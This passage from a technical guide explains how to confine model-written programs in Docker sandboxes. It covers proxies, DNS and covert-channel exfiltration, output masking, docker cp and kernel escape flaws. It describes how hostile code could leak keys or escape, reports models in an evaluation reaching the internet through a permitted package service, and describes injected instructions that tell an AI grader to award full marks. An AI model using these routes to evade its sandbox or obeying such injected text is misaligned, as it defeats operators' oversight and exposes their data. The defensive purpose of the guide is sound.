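Calls to a language model can also stay outside the container. The harness sends the model a prompt, receives a program, runs it in the container and reads the output. For another attempt, the harness sends the output to the model and runs the next version in a new container. The model's API key never enters the container. Anthropic's guide places the whole agent inside the sandbox, including the part that calls the model, so that container needs a route to the model's service. Keeping the agent's loop in the harness avoids that route but puts more code on the trusted side, and that code has to treat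 everything the container prints as hostile.

### No network, a list of addresses or a proxy

An agent may have to do work that cannot be prepared in advance, such as searching documentation or testing a program against a live service. The operator then has to approve a destination, which opens a permitted channel, a path the sandbox is meant to use to send data out.

One way to allow a single destination is to connect the container to a network and add firewall rules that permit only certain addresses and ports. The rules must be on the host, outside the container, so that the program can't change them. Service operators publish names rather than addresses, so the names have to be translated first. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock looks up each approved name once, at the start, and uses that address for the whole run. This prevents DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes a name's address after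 the check, but a long job can fail if the service moves to another address. Sandlock doesn't support patterns such as "any name ending in `example.org`", because it couldn't check them against a fixed address.

The other way is to leave the container without a network and give it a proxy through a Unix socket, as in Anthropic's guide. A request to an approved package index then takes this route:

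1. The program's web library reads the `HTTPS_PROXY` setting and connects to a port on the container's loopback interface.
2. A small relay in the container passes the data to the mounted socket.
3. The proxy on the host reads the requested name and compares it with its list. It refuses a name that is not on the list.
4. For an approved name, the proxy looks up the address itself and opens the connection.
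5. The program and the package index set up an encrypted session through that connection. The proxy forwards the data but cannot read it.

The program never has to look up a name or contact an outside address. The seccomp filter must allow Unix sockets, and IPv4 sockets for the loopback connection, so the 40-call profile would need extra rules.

Both methods can work, but mistakes have milder consequences with the proxy. If somebody deletes the firewall rules, a container on a normal network can reach the whole internet, whereas a container without a network can reach nothing if the proxy crashes. Anthropic points out that some programs ignore the proxy setting, including the built-in `fetch` function of Node.js unless the user turns on proxy support. On a normal network, those programs would bypass the proxy unless a firewall stopped them, but without a network their requests fail.

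| Setting | What the operator can restrict | What a hostile program can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | All network traffic | Use sockets, devices or folders that the operator has shared | Someone has to prepare libraries and inputs |
| Approved addresses | Address, port and protocol | Send data to any site or account at an approved address | Jobs fail when a service changes its address |
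| Proxy that checks names | The name that the program requests | Send data to any account under an approved name, and sometimes to other sites at the same provider | Programs must support a proxy |
| Proxy that also decrypts traffic | The kind of request, the account and the content | Hide data in requests that the rules allow | Certificates to manage, and more trusted code that reads hostile input |

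A proxy that checks only domain names can let a program reach an unapproved site. Large hosting companies serve many websites from the same machines, so a program can give the proxy an approved name and then, inside the encrypted session, ask the same machine for a different site. This is called domain fronting, and it works only if the hosting company allows the two names to differ. Anthropic and Docker both warn about it in the documentation for their proxies.

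A proxy that decrypts the traffic can compare the two names and reject the request. The operator has to install the proxy's certificate in the image so that programs accept the proxy in place of the real site. Programs that keep their own list of trusted certificates will refuse to connect until the certificate is added to that list too. For a service known in advance, it is often easier to have the program send unencrypted requests to the proxy, which checks them, encrypts them and forwards them. Claude Code has a setting for this.

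### An approved destination adds its own reach

An operator who permits connections to one service is trusting that service not to pass data on or fetch things for the program. If it does either, the program can exchange data with other machines while connecting only to the approved one. Many services are designed to do one or the other. A code-hosting site lets any user publish files, a package server may download a missing package from the internet on request, and a translation site may open whatever web address it receives.

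According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, models in a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 were running in an environment with no direct internet access but with a permitted package service. The models reached the internet and then parts of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

Docker warns that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` also allows access to everything its users put there, and that an agent could use the domain to send data out. Blocking uploads doesn't fully prevent this, because a program can put data in the address of a page it requests, where anyone who can read the server's logs can find it.

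The best fix is to allow a service that can do very little. For example, a package server can hold a fixed set of files that the team has chosen, with no internet connection and read-only access for the container. The container then can't use the server to reach other networks. The server still needs updates, because a flaw in it could give a hostile program control of a machine outside the sandbox.

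If the job needs the wider service, the operator can put a narrower one in front of it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the web version of Claude Code does this for git. The sandbox holds a credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks the credential and the content of the request, for example to confirm that the agent is changing only its assigned branch, then adds the real GitHub token and forwards the request. The agent can still put private data into its own branch, so the data is protected only if no outsider can read that branch.

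### One address, many accounts

Suppose the team approves `storage.example`, a cloud service where it keeps its test data. The service's thousands of other customers use the same address. A hostile program can carry an access key for an attacker's account and upload the input file there. The firewall and the name-checking proxy allow the upload because it goes to an approved destination. Wang and Zheng therefore call a list of approved addresses and ports "necessary but not sufficient". Their example of a shared address is the language model's own service, which other people's accounts also use.

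To separate the accounts, the proxy has to read the requests, which means decrypting them. It can then do three things:

- remove any key that the program supplies
- add the team's own key, which the program never sees
- refuse requests for folders or accounts other than the approved one

If the proxy added the team's key without removing any key the program sent, the team's key would be protected, but the program could still reach the attacker's account. Even with all three measures, the program can use the team's key through the proxy for anything the key permits, which may include deleting files. The team should create a key for this job alone that can only read one folder.

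These measures narrow the channel without closing it. Anthropic concedes that any sandbox with outgoing network access can leak data the agent can read. An operator who has to approve a destination should therefore also check the container and remove any file that would do harm if leaked.

### Name lookup as a way out

A program can send data to an attacker through DNS lookups, without connecting to the attacker's machine. When a resolver has no cached answer for a name, it forwards the query to the server responsible for that domain. The domain's owner runs that server and can record every name it receives. If the program puts secret text at the start of a name in the attacker's domain and looks it up, the attacker receives the text, even if a firewall blocks every connection the program then attempts. A full name can hold about 250 characters, enough for a typical access key.

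Docker's own networking once had this flaw. Operators can create an "internal" network, whose containers can reach each other and the host but nothing further. Docker's documentation said that this isolated them completely from the outside. Docker's *CVE-2024-29018* explains why it did not:

1. The Docker daemon answers name lookups for these containers. It forwards names it doesn't recognise to the host's usual resolver.
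2. It normally sends the question from inside the container's network namespace. On an internal network, the question then goes nowhere, as it should.
3. Many Linux hosts run their resolver on a loopback address. A container can't reach it, because the container has its own loopback interface.
4. To make lookups work on such hosts, the daemon sent the question from the host's namespace instead. The restrictions on the internal network didn't apply there, and the question went out to the internet.

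The developers first proposed the fix in public as an ordinary bug fix because they had not recognised the flaw as a security problem. GitLab's *CVE-2024-29018* (2024) lists 23.0.11, 25.0.5 and 26.0.0-rc3 as the first fixed versions and rates the flaw as medium severity. An operator who cannot upgrade can set a resolver address with the `--dns` option, which makes the daemon send every DNS query from inside the container's namespace.

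Even a repaired internal network isolates containers less than `none` does. Containers on it can exchange data, so program 421 could pass its answer to program 422. They can also contact any service on the host that listens on the network's gateway address.

The same leak appears whenever an operator blocks all outside connections but leaves a general resolver available, usually because programs fail in confusing ways without one. The resolver lets a small amount of traffic reach any domain. With a list of approved addresses, the operator can block name lookup entirely and use Docker's `--add-host` option to write the few approved names into `/etc/hosts`. With a proxy, the container needs no resolver, but this prevents the leak only if the proxy checks each name against its list before looking it up. Otherwise, the lookup has already sent the name out by the time the proxy refuses the connection.

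## How can data still leave through the outputs a sandbox must permit?

Without network access, program 421 can still hide stolen data in the JSON result that the harness reads. It can also signal through behavior not usually considered output, such as how long it runs or whether it crashes. No setting closes all of these paths, because a program with no visible effects would produce no usable result. However, an operator can calculate how much data each path can carry and then reduce that amount.

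### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) gave that name to the problem of a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it passes none of the data to the program's owner. In the test job, the harness is in the customer's position and must confine program 421.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

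- Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a file in the owner's folder or a message to another process. Some are hard to spot. If the system stops one program from writing a file while another is reading it, a confined program can signal a bit just by opening the file or leaving it closed.
- Legitimate channels carry output that the job requires. Lampson's example was the bill for the service, because the program's owner has to receive a copy. In the test job, it is the JSON result.
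- Covert channels are effects "not intended for information transfer at all". For instance, a program can alternate between calculating and using the disk, and another program can read the pattern from changes in its own speed.

Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids the confined program to call any other program. He rejected it as impractical, since even a request to the operating system is a call. He proposed these rules instead:

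- Transitivity: any program that the confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well.
- Masking: the caller decides what goes into the legitimate and covert channels.
- Enforcement: the operating system makes the program's covert effects match what the caller specified, for example by slowing the program down.

The program must also keep no state between calls. The test job meets this condition by starting a new container for each program.

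Enforcement can take a lot of resources, so Lampson suggested limiting how much data the covert channels can carry when customers can accept some leakage. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a similar view in Steven Lipner's 1975 reply. He thought that systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels brought a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

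A hardened container without a network removes most storage channels. The result and the covert channels remain, and whether they leak anything depends on who sees them. In Lampson's problem, the caller already owns the data, so the harness may safely read a result that contains a secret. The secret leaks when the team publishes that result, sends it to another company's model or shows it to the person who submitted the job. The operator should therefore start by listing everyone who sees the results, the error messages and the timing.

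### Why a system call filter cannot help

When program 421 prints its result, it makes a `write` system call. The filter receives the text's length and memory address but not the text, so a legitimate 300-byte result and a 300-byte result containing an access key can produce identical records.

A seccomp filter can't read the text a program writes. Even if it could, it would have to detect the secret, and a program can encrypt a key or encode it as a series of believable measurements. The filter can refuse any single `write` longer than 4,096 bytes, but it stores nothing about earlier calls, so the program could split a longer output across two writes. The harness receives the whole output and can limit its total size.

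Timing is even further out of the filter's reach, because a program can run for longer without making any system call.

### How many bits a run can reveal

Suppose that somebody who watches a run can distinguish *N* different outcomes. A secret of *b* bits has 2^*b* possible values. To identify the secret with certainty from the outcome, the observer needs a different outcome for each value, so 2^*b* can't be larger than *N*. A run with *N* distinguishable outcomes therefore reveals at most

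log₂ *N* bits.

The bound holds for any method of hiding the data, including methods the operator doesn't know about. *k* runs have *N*^*k* combinations of outcomes, so the limit is *k* times as many bits. The limits for different outputs of the same run also add up.

The table applies the bound to the test job, with a 256-bit key as the secret.

| What the observer sees | Distinguishable outcomes | Bits per run, at most | Runs needed for one key | Bits in 1,000 runs |
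|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 4,096-byte result | 2^32,768 | 32,768 | 1 (room for 128 keys) | 32,768,000 |
| The exit status | 256 | 8 | 32 | 8,000 |
| The run time, in 60 one-second steps | 60 | 5.9 | 44 | 5,907 |
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 | 256 | 1,000 |

A JSON result has to be text, so it holds slightly less. A common encoding with 64 characters carries 6 bits per character, so a key takes 43 characters and 95 keys fit in the result.

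The last column applies when every program can read the same secret and each sends a different part of it, which a model can arrange because it writes all 1,000 programs. The figures are upper limits because, on a busy machine, a program that tries to stop after 17 seconds may stop after 18, and the observer then reads the wrong value. Such noise lowers the rate but rarely stops the leak. Lampson pointed out that a suitable encoding can transmit a message reliably as long as the program has some effect on what the observer measures.

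How much data can leak depends on how the team reports its results. If it publishes whether each of the 1,000 programs passed, it releases up to 1,000 bits, enough for three keys. If it publishes only the number that passed, there are 1,001 possible outcomes, so the whole job can reveal just under 10 bits.

### Making the result carry less

Most tasks need far fewer than 32,768 bits for an honest answer. Suppose each program must count the rows in its input file and average one column. If the row count is below 10,000 and the average is given as a whole number of hundredths below 100,000, there are a billion possible results, which take about 30 bits to encode.

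The harness gets this reduction only if it writes the final result itself. A program can spell the same two numbers in many ways, with extra spaces, a different order of fields or additional fields that nobody reads. Ten fields can appear in more than 3.6 million orders, which is almost 22 bits. The harness should therefore extract the expected values and discard the original text:

```
def clean(raw):
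    if len(raw) > 4096:
        return None
    try:
        data = json.loads(raw)
        rows, mean = data["rows"], data["mean"]
    except (ValueError, KeyError, TypeError, RecursionError):
        return None
    if type(rows) is not int or not 0 <= rows < 10_000:
        return None
    if type(mean) is not int or not 0 <= mean < 100_000:
        return None
    return {"rows": rows, "mean": mean}
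```

This is a limited form of Lampson's masking rule, since the caller decides which values can pass. The function returns `None` for every kind of bad result, because a different error message for each kind would let the program produce more distinct outcomes.

If the harness has the right answer, it can compare the program's answer with it and release only a pass or a fail. The program can then leak at most one bit, and it must deliberately give a wrong answer to send one of the two values. The harness should not publish the program's own number even when it passes. If the check accepts an average within five hundredths of the true one, the program can choose among 11 accepted values, which carry about 3.5 bits.

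Free text is much harder to restrict. A program or model that writes a summary can choose among many accurate wordings, and its choice can carry a message. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, calls this a content-selection channel and requires fixed templates or lists of permitted values for sensitive work. This defence can't be used when the output has to be an essay, so the operator has to restrict who reads the essay.

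### Error messages, exit status and run time

Teams often check the result carefully but forget the error messages. If the harness accepts up to a megabyte of other output, that output can hold 256 times as much data as the 4,096-byte result. The team may need the messages to find bugs, but it can keep them in a private folder and out of the published results. When the harness prompts a model for another attempt, it can send an error type from a fixed list instead of the full message. With 20 types, the error reveals at most 4.3 bits per attempt.

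The exit status is easy to restrict. If the harness records only whether the status was zero, a program can leak one bit through it instead of eight. The team then can't tell from the published results whether a program ran out of memory or raised an exception.

Run time is harder to handle because many evaluations measure speed. The harness can round each time to "under 10 seconds", "10 seconds or more" or "timed out", so that each reported time carries at most 1.6 bits. It can also hide the time completely by keeping every container for the full 60 seconds, but this makes the job much slower. If programs normally take two seconds each and run 16 at a time, a job that would finish in about two minutes would instead take just over an hour.

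The harness can usually stop each container as soon as it finishes and release all 1,000 results together, so an outsider sees only how long the whole job took. *AgenticOS* similarly collects agents' requests to outside services and sends them in fixed time windows. It also pads outputs to standard sizes, because encryption doesn't hide a message's length. According to its documentation, these measures leave some covert channels open and are meant only to make them slow enough to monitor.

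### Channels between containers on one machine

The observer can also be another program on the same host. Two containers without a shared file or network still share a disk, a kernel and a processor. If one uses a shared resource heavily, the other may slow down, and that delay can signal data to it. Researchers have measured how much data such channels carry, although not always between containers.

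In *Sync+Sync*, Jiang and Wang (2023) sent data between programs by timing `fsync`, a system call that forces a file's data onto the disk. A call took about 21 microseconds when nothing else was using the disk and 43 when another program was also calling `fsync`. The sending program signalled by either calling `fsync` repeatedly or waiting, while the receiving program timed its own calls. Neither had to read or change the other's files.

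Other channels depend on the kernel. *KernelSnitch* (Maar, Juffinger and colleagues) measured how long the kernel takes to search its internal tables, which depends on how many entries other processes have added. *Eviction Notice* (Neela, Juffinger and colleagues) used the page cache, where the kernel keeps recently read files. A program can tell whether another process has read a file by checking whether the file is in the cache. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even programs on separate graphics cards can communicate, because both cards use the host's memory.

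| Shared resource | Rate in bits per second | Between which programs | Date and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk, through `fsync` (Jiang and Wang) | About 20,000, with 0.4% errors between files and a similar capacity between containers | Docker containers | 2023; Docker 20.10.14, one SATA solid-state drive, no other load |
| Same disk (Jiang and Wang) | At most about 1,200 | Virtual machines | 2023; same server |
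| Kernel tables (Maar and colleagues) | 580,000, with 2.8% errors | Processes | February 2025; mainly an Intel i7-1260P |
| Page cache (Neela and colleagues) | About 300,000, with almost no errors | Processes | February 2026; AMD Ryzen 7 7700X, Linux 6.8 |
| Host memory (Song and colleagues) | 20, with almost no errors | Processes on separate graphics cards | November 2026; servers with several NVIDIA cards |

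Only the top row gives a rate between containers. Neela and colleagues detected events in other containers, such as somebody starting a shell, and Song and colleagues observed their timing signal across container boundaries, but neither group measured a transmission rate between containers. The kernel tables may be just as easy to reach from a container. One of them belongs to `futex`, which the 40-call profile allows because Python's locks need it.

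At 20,000 bits a second, a program could send 1.2 million bits during its 60 seconds, about 36 times the size of the permitted result. If the machine also runs a container with internet access, that container could pass the data on.

Other activity on the machine reduces the rate. Jiang and Wang calculate the capacity *C* of their channel from the number of signals per second, *B*, and the share of signals that arrive wrong, *p*:

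*C* = *B* × [1 − *p* log₂(1/*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*))]

At 20,000 signals a second and 0.4% errors, the formula gives about 19,200 bits a second. When a simulated mail server was forcing data to the same disk, the error rate was 38% even at 833 signals a second. The formula still gives about 36 bits a second in that case, so a program could send a 256-bit key in roughly seven seconds. These error rates come from tests between files, but the containers behaved similarly under load.

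A strict system call filter can block some of these channels. For example, the 40-call profile leaves out `fsync`. A read-only file system might not block the `fsync` channel by itself, because the channel also works with files that neither program modifies. The profile also leaves out `cachestat`, which the fastest page-cache method uses and which the kernel developers restricted in February 2025. But the profile can't stop a program from timing ordinary reads.

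That matters for the test job because all 1,000 containers use the same image. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (Abudraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that containers built from one image share its files in the host's page cache, and that the timing signal persists even between some virtual machines. Giving each sandbox its own storage device, or making reads bypass the cache, weakened or removed the signal. Both options give up some of the speed and disk savings that sharing provides.

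The simplest defence is a machine that runs only this job. Programs 421 and 422 may still be able to signal to each other, which could spoil the measurement if they exchange answers, but neither can send data off the machine except through the harness. A separate disk is not a reliable substitute, since Jiang and Wang also got their channel to work between two drives. A rented virtual machine is not reliable either, because other customers may be using the same hardware.

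### Choosing among the defences

Each defence has a cost, and an operator whose container holds nothing worth stealing needs few of them.

| Channel | Defence | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Put no secrets in the container | The input file and whatever the model wrote into the program | Someone has to prepare harmless test data |
| Content of the result | Fixed format, rewritten by the harness | About 30 bits in the example above | Unsuitable for free text |
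| Length of the result | Size cap and, if outsiders can see the length, padding | Up to 8 bits for each permitted byte | Long honest results fail |
| Exit status | Record only zero or not zero | 1 bit | Less information about failures |
| Run time | Round it, or release all results together | 1.6 bits per run if rounded | Cruder speed measurements or later results |
| Repeated runs | Fewer runs, or publish only the total | Just under 10 bits for a total out of 1,000 | Less precise or less detailed results |
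| Shared hardware | A machine for this job alone | Signals between the job's own programs | Paying for capacity that other jobs can't use |

Keeping secrets out of the container is the only defence that works against undiscovered channels. That means keeping them out of the model's prompt too. If a model reads an access key, it can put the key in the text of a program it writes, and the container can't protect a secret that arrives with the program.

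Some jobs need confidential input, such as medical records. The team can often test the programs on invented records with the same columns and run only the best program on the real data. Then only one run, instead of 1,000, has access to confidential data, and a person has time to read that program first.

Cutting the number of runs is less attractive because it makes the measured pass rate less precise. With a pass rate around one half, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 runs and 5 for 100. Publishing only the total number of passes keeps the precision of 1,000 runs and reveals less than publishing the individual results of even 100.

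### Results that harm their reader

Malicious code can also use a result to attack the tool that opens it. This can do more damage than a leak because such tools usually run outside the sandbox, with network access and the team's permissions.

Some file formats, most famously Python's `pickle`, can run code when a program loads them. A pickle file stores objects with instructions for rebuilding them, and those instructions can call almost any function. A harness that loads a hostile pickle file therefore runs the sandboxed program's code on the host. JSON holds only data, so loading it doesn't run code, but a value from it is still dangerous if the harness uses it as a file name or as part of a command. Spreadsheets are also risky because they treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula.

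Coding agents return whole projects, and ordinary development tools run parts of a project automatically. The Python test tool pytest, for example, runs any file called `conftest.py` that it finds in the folders it tests. Someone who copies the agent's work to a laptop and starts the tests has therefore run the agent's code outside the sandbox. The tests should run in a new sandbox, and the team should read the changes before anyone uses them elsewhere. The tool that copies the results out should also refuse symbolic links, which are files that point to another path. Otherwise, a result could point to a private file on the host, and the tool would read that file instead.

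Displaying a program's output can leak data even when the sandbox has no network access. If the team's results page shows images that the output refers to, the browser fetches each image from the address in the output, and any stolen data in that address reaches the server's owner. Many chat tools also fetch a preview of every link in a message, so data can leak without anyone clicking. Showing results as plain text prevents both, but makes reports less attractive.

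A model that reads the result may follow instructions hidden in it, which is indirect prompt injection again. A model that grades the 1,000 results could give program 421 full marks because its output included an instruction to do so. If the grader can also send email or browse the web, the instructions could make it leak the other results. Lampson's transitivity rule suggests treating the grader as untrusted and confining it too, without tools or secrets. When a task has a definite answer, a few lines of ordinary code can grade it without following any instructions in the output.

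### The flaws in docker cp

Copying a file out of a container can be risky even if nobody opens it. Docker's `docker cp` command copies files between a container and the host. The Docker daemon does part of this work as root on the host, among files that a hostile program may control. On 18 May 2026, Docker released Engine 29.5.1 to fix three flaws in the command.

CVE-2026-41567 arose because the Docker daemon entered a container's file system before decompressing an archive that a user had sent there. The daemon therefore looked for the decompression program among the container's files instead of the host's, and ran it with root privileges on the host. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-41567* (2026) explains that a malicious image could supply its own version of that program. The patch that Debian prepared for its older Docker package makes the daemon decompress the archive first.

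CVE-2026-41568 and CVE-2026-42306 were both races between check and use, the same kind of flaw that makes it unsafe for a filter to read file names from a program's memory. A process in the container could change a path while `docker cp` was preparing its mounts. According to BellSoft's *CVE-2026-41568* (2026), the first flaw let an attacker create empty files or folders anywhere on the host. CVE-2026-42306 was more severe, scoring 7.2 out of 10 against 6.1. It let the process redirect a mount to a host path of its choice, which could overwrite host files, according to BellSoft's *CVE-2026-42306* (2026).

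Debian's patches for CVE-2026-42306 resolve symbolic links inside the container and keep a reference to the mount's target so the path can't change after the check. The patch for CVE-2026-41568 stops symbolic links from redirecting the copy outside the container.

More flaws of this kind followed. Docker Engine 29.7.0, released in July, fixed CVE-2026-17106, which could let a malicious container create or overwrite files on the host, according to NHS Digital's *Docker Releases Security Updates for Docker Copy Functionality*. In November, version 29.10.1 fixed CVE-2026-135124, which could let a process in a running container make a read-only mount writable while `docker cp` was copying files into the container. The copied files could then change the host folder behind the mount. An operator who stopped updating at 29.5.1 would still have both flaws.

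The hardened command avoids `docker cp` because the harness reads the result from standard output, a stream of bytes with no file names, links or archives for the daemon to interpret. If a job has to return files, its harness should wait until the container has stopped before copying them, so that no process inside can change them during the copy. It should also leave out `--rm`, which would delete the container as soon as it stopped.

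## What happens when the shared kernel or the container runtime has a flaw?

Every layer described so far depends on the kernel working correctly, and the container also depends on the runtime that builds it. Both the kernel and the runtime contain bugs. On 29 April 2026, researchers published Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in the kernel since 2017. A program in an ordinary Docker container could exploit it without special privileges or a network.

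### Why one kernel flaw can defeat every layer

The kernel keeps each process's user ID, capabilities, namespaces and filters in its own memory and consults them when the process makes a request. A program that finds a way to write to that memory can change those records and so become root on the host, regain the capabilities that `--cap-drop ALL` removed and move into the host's network namespace.

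A program can exploit a kernel flaw only if it can reach the flawed code. A seccomp-bpf filter keeps that code from running if it blocks the system call that leads there. If the job needs that call, as it may need `read` or `mmap`, the filter has to allow it. The other layers then help only if one of them blocks the operation before the kernel reaches the flawed code.

`--network none` doesn't prevent such an attack because the hostile program is already on the machine and only has to make system calls. The missing network normally keeps the program from sending out what it finds, but a program that controls the kernel can use the host's network card.

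Many kernel flaws give an attacker less than full control. Some only crash the machine, which in the test job would stop every running program. Others let a program read kernel memory, which may hold other processes' data. Copy Fail let a program change files it had permission only to read.

### How Copy Fail worked

Linux lets programs use the kernel's encryption code through `AF_ALG` sockets. The Copy Fail flaw (CVE-2026-31431) was in `algif_aead`, the part of this interface that handles authenticated encryption, which hides data and detects tampering. In *CVE-2026-31431*, a notice sent to the oss-security mailing list on the day of publication, Schaumann (2026) attributed the flaw to an optimisation that developers had added in 2017.

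The optimisation made the code work in place, writing its output over its input instead of into separate memory. That is safe only if the program is allowed to change all the memory it uses. Here, some of that memory could belong to the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copies of recently read files. The fix returns to separate memory for input and output. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-31431*, working in place had never brought any benefit in this part of the kernel.

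Docker explains that an attacker could change the data that every process on the host got from any readable file. The file on disk stayed the same, so the change lasted only until the kernel dropped the cached copy from memory.

A default container could reach the flaw because Docker's filter allowed `AF_ALG` sockets, and creating one takes no capability. Most of the hardened command would not have helped:

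| Setting | Effect against Copy Fail |
|---|---|
| `--user 10001:10001` and `--cap-drop ALL` | None, because the flaw needed no privileges |
| `no-new-privileges` | Blocks the most direct way to become root, through an altered setuid program in the container, but not the altering of files |
| `--read-only` and the `readonly` mount | None, because the change went into the cached copy without the usual permission check |
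| `--network none` | None, because `AF_ALG` sockets don't use a network |
| Image pinned by digest | None, because Docker checks the digest when it downloads the image, not each time a program reads a file |
| Docker's default filter before version 29.4.2 | None |
| The 40-call profile | Stops the attack, because it allows neither `socket` nor 32-bit calls |

All containers on a host share the page cache, including the cached files of the image that the 1,000 test containers use. If program 421 had altered the cached copy of a Python library, programs 422 to 1,000 could have run the altered version even in fresh containers, because `--rm` deletes a container's own files but leaves the image's cached files in memory.

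Docker's release notes describe the danger as privilege escalation inside the container, while Moby's *Releases*, the notes for Docker's security profiles, describes it as container escape. Operators should plan for an escape because, according to Docker itself, the altered files are visible to the host and to every other container that uses them.

### Five weeks from report to disclosure

The dates before publication come from gengstah, in *CVE-2026-31431*, a security researcher's notes, and the later ones from Docker and Moby.

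- 23 March 2026: the discoverers report the flaw to the kernel's security team.
- 1 April: the fix enters the main version of the kernel.
- 29 April: the flaw becomes public, along with a working exploit.
- 30 April: Docker's developers publish a seccomp profile that refuses `AF_ALG`.
- 1 May: Docker Engine 29.4.2 includes a stricter version of that profile.
- 6 May: version 29.4.3 replaces part of it with AppArmor and SELinux rules.

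The fix had therefore been public for four weeks before most people heard of the flaw. Its official description mentions removing needless complexity but not security, so readers would have had little reason to hurry. *CVE-2026-31431*, a later mailing list message by sam, pointed out that no kernel series before 6.18 had the fix when the flaw became public. Many servers run older series. Docker's account, posted on 27 May, still listed Ubuntu as waiting for a repaired kernel.

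The public exploit was a Python script, so any of the 1,000 test programs could have contained a copy of it. Real attackers seem to have used the flaw. Its record in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431 (GCVE-0-2026-31431)* links to the catalogue where CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists flaws with known attacks.

### Why Docker needed two attempts

Docker added filter rules to keep containers from reaching the flawed kernel code, which it could not fix itself. The rules blocked direct `socket` calls that requested `AF_ALG` but did not cover `socketcall`, an older 32-bit call that passes the address family in memory, where the filter can't read it.

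Deleting `socketcall` from the list of allowed calls would not have closed this gap. According to Moby's notes, when a profile allows `socket` and also lists a 32-bit architecture, libseccomp automatically adds a rule that allows socket creation through `socketcall`. That rule checks only that the call creates a socket, not which kind.

Adding an ordinary rule to refuse `socketcall` also fails, because runc treats a rule as redundant if it returns the same error as the profile's default action. runc never passes that rule to libseccomp, so the automatic permission remains. The developers therefore made `socketcall` return "not implemented" instead of the default "permission denied". Custom profiles can have the same problem, because they may permit `socketcall` without naming it. The 40-call profile avoids this problem by listing only the 64-bit architecture.

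The block on `socketcall` affected more people than Docker's developers expected. They had assumed that most current 32-bit software used the direct `socket` call added in Linux 4.3. But 32-bit Go programs and older 32-bit versions of the C library send every socket operation through `socketcall`, so the block also affected the game server tool SteamCMD and some Windows programs running under Wine.

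For people who needed such a program immediately, Docker (2026) offered a profile that allowed `socketcall` again, but warned that containers using it could still exploit Copy Fail. It also warned against turning the filter off altogether. A forum post, *Docker 29.4.2 breaks SteamCMD in AMP containers with CreateBoundSocket error + FIX*, recommends a profile that allows both `socketcall` and `AF_ALG`, which removes the protection completely. This profile is safe against Copy Fail only on a repaired kernel, and the post tells readers to check that they are running one.

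Docker 29.4.3 allowed `socketcall` again and used AppArmor and SELinux to block `AF_ALG` sockets instead. The `docker-default` AppArmor profile gained one line, `deny network alg,`. For SELinux, Docker wrote a policy module that forbids containers to create these sockets. The seccomp filter still refuses `AF_ALG` in direct `socket` calls.

Docker's table of blocked calls is out of date. It still listed `socketcall` as denied in August 2026, although Moby's notes for the 6 May profile show that the block had been reversed. The AppArmor and SELinux rules that Docker added for `AF_VSOCK` in September would have been unnecessary if the seccomp filter still blocked `socketcall`.

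### What stayed open after the second attempt

Docker's account begins by telling readers that they are not exposed if they run version 29.4.3 or later, or a repaired kernel. That is too broad. Further down, the same account says that `socketcall` remains open on systems without AppArmor or SELinux. On an unrepaired kernel, three kinds of host could therefore have version 29.4.3 and still be exposed:

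- hosts with neither AppArmor nor SELinux
- Red Hat systems where nobody has turned on SELinux support in the Docker daemon, which is off by default
- hosts that run Docker in rootless mode without SELinux, because rootless mode doesn't support AppArmor

On such a host, the operator can close the remaining route with a custom profile that refuses all 32-bit calls.

Docker 29.4.3 also fixed a problem with loading AppArmor profiles. In earlier versions, restarting the daemon after an upgrade did not load the new profile, so a host could run new software with old rules until somebody rebooted it.

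Nine days after Copy Fail, the oss-security list was discussing another flaw, Dirty Frag, that let ordinary users become root on Linux. In *Dirty Frag*, Shepherd (2026) quotes Greg Dahlman's suggestion that each system have a short list of permitted socket families. He thought most people need only five: local sockets, IPv4, IPv6, messages to and from the kernel's networking code, and raw packets.

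His suggestion fits Docker's filter, which uses an allowlist for system calls but a blocklist for socket families. `AF_ALG` was not on that blocklist when Copy Fail became public. *Merge pull request #29076 from justincormack/seccomp-socket-to-them* (van Stijn, 2017) had added a broader block on unusual families, but Docker withdrew it because programs could get around it through `socketcall`. Version 29.10.0 blocked more families in November 2026, but the filter still allows any family it doesn't name. A profile for hostile code should allow only the one or two families that the job needs, or none.

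### Kernel flaws that the default settings did block

Docker's defaults have also kept containers away from real flaws before anyone knew about them. Docker keeps a list of such cases. Two from 2016 show how the filter helped:

- CVE-2016-0728 was in the kernel's key store. Certain `keyctl` calls made the kernel go on using memory that it had already released, and a program could use this to gain privileges. Docker's filter refuses `keyctl` because all containers share the key store.
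- CVE-2016-2383 let a program read any part of the kernel's memory through a flaw in the code that runs BPF programs. The default filter refuses `bpf`, the call for loading such programs. The kernel also uses BPF for seccomp filters, but it loads those through a different call.

In both cases, Docker had blocked the call for a general reason, and the block also protected against a flaw that nobody had foreseen.

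CVE-2022-0185, a kernel flaw from 2022, shows how much depends on the filter being switched on. Exploiting it required a capability that an ordinary user could get by calling `unshare` to create new namespaces. Datadog uses it as an example of an attack that Docker's filter stops by blocking `unshare`. But Aqua Security's *CVE-2022-0185 Linux kernel container escape in Kubernetes* showed that the same container was vulnerable under Kubernetes, which switched the filter off by default. An operator who moves the test job from Docker to Kubernetes has to turn the filter on in the job's settings or for the whole cluster.

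| Flaw | What it involved | What stopped it in a default Docker container |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2015-3290 and CVE-2015-5157 | `modify_ldt`, a call for old programs that manage memory in segments | Nothing |
| CVE-2016-0728 | `keyctl` | The filter |
| CVE-2016-2383 | `bpf` | The filter |
| CVE-2016-3134, 4997 and 4998 | Requests to replace firewall rules, through `setsockopt` | The missing `NET_ADMIN` capability |
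| CVE-2022-0185 | `unshare` | The filter |
| CVE-2022-0492 | A cgroup setting | The filter or AppArmor |
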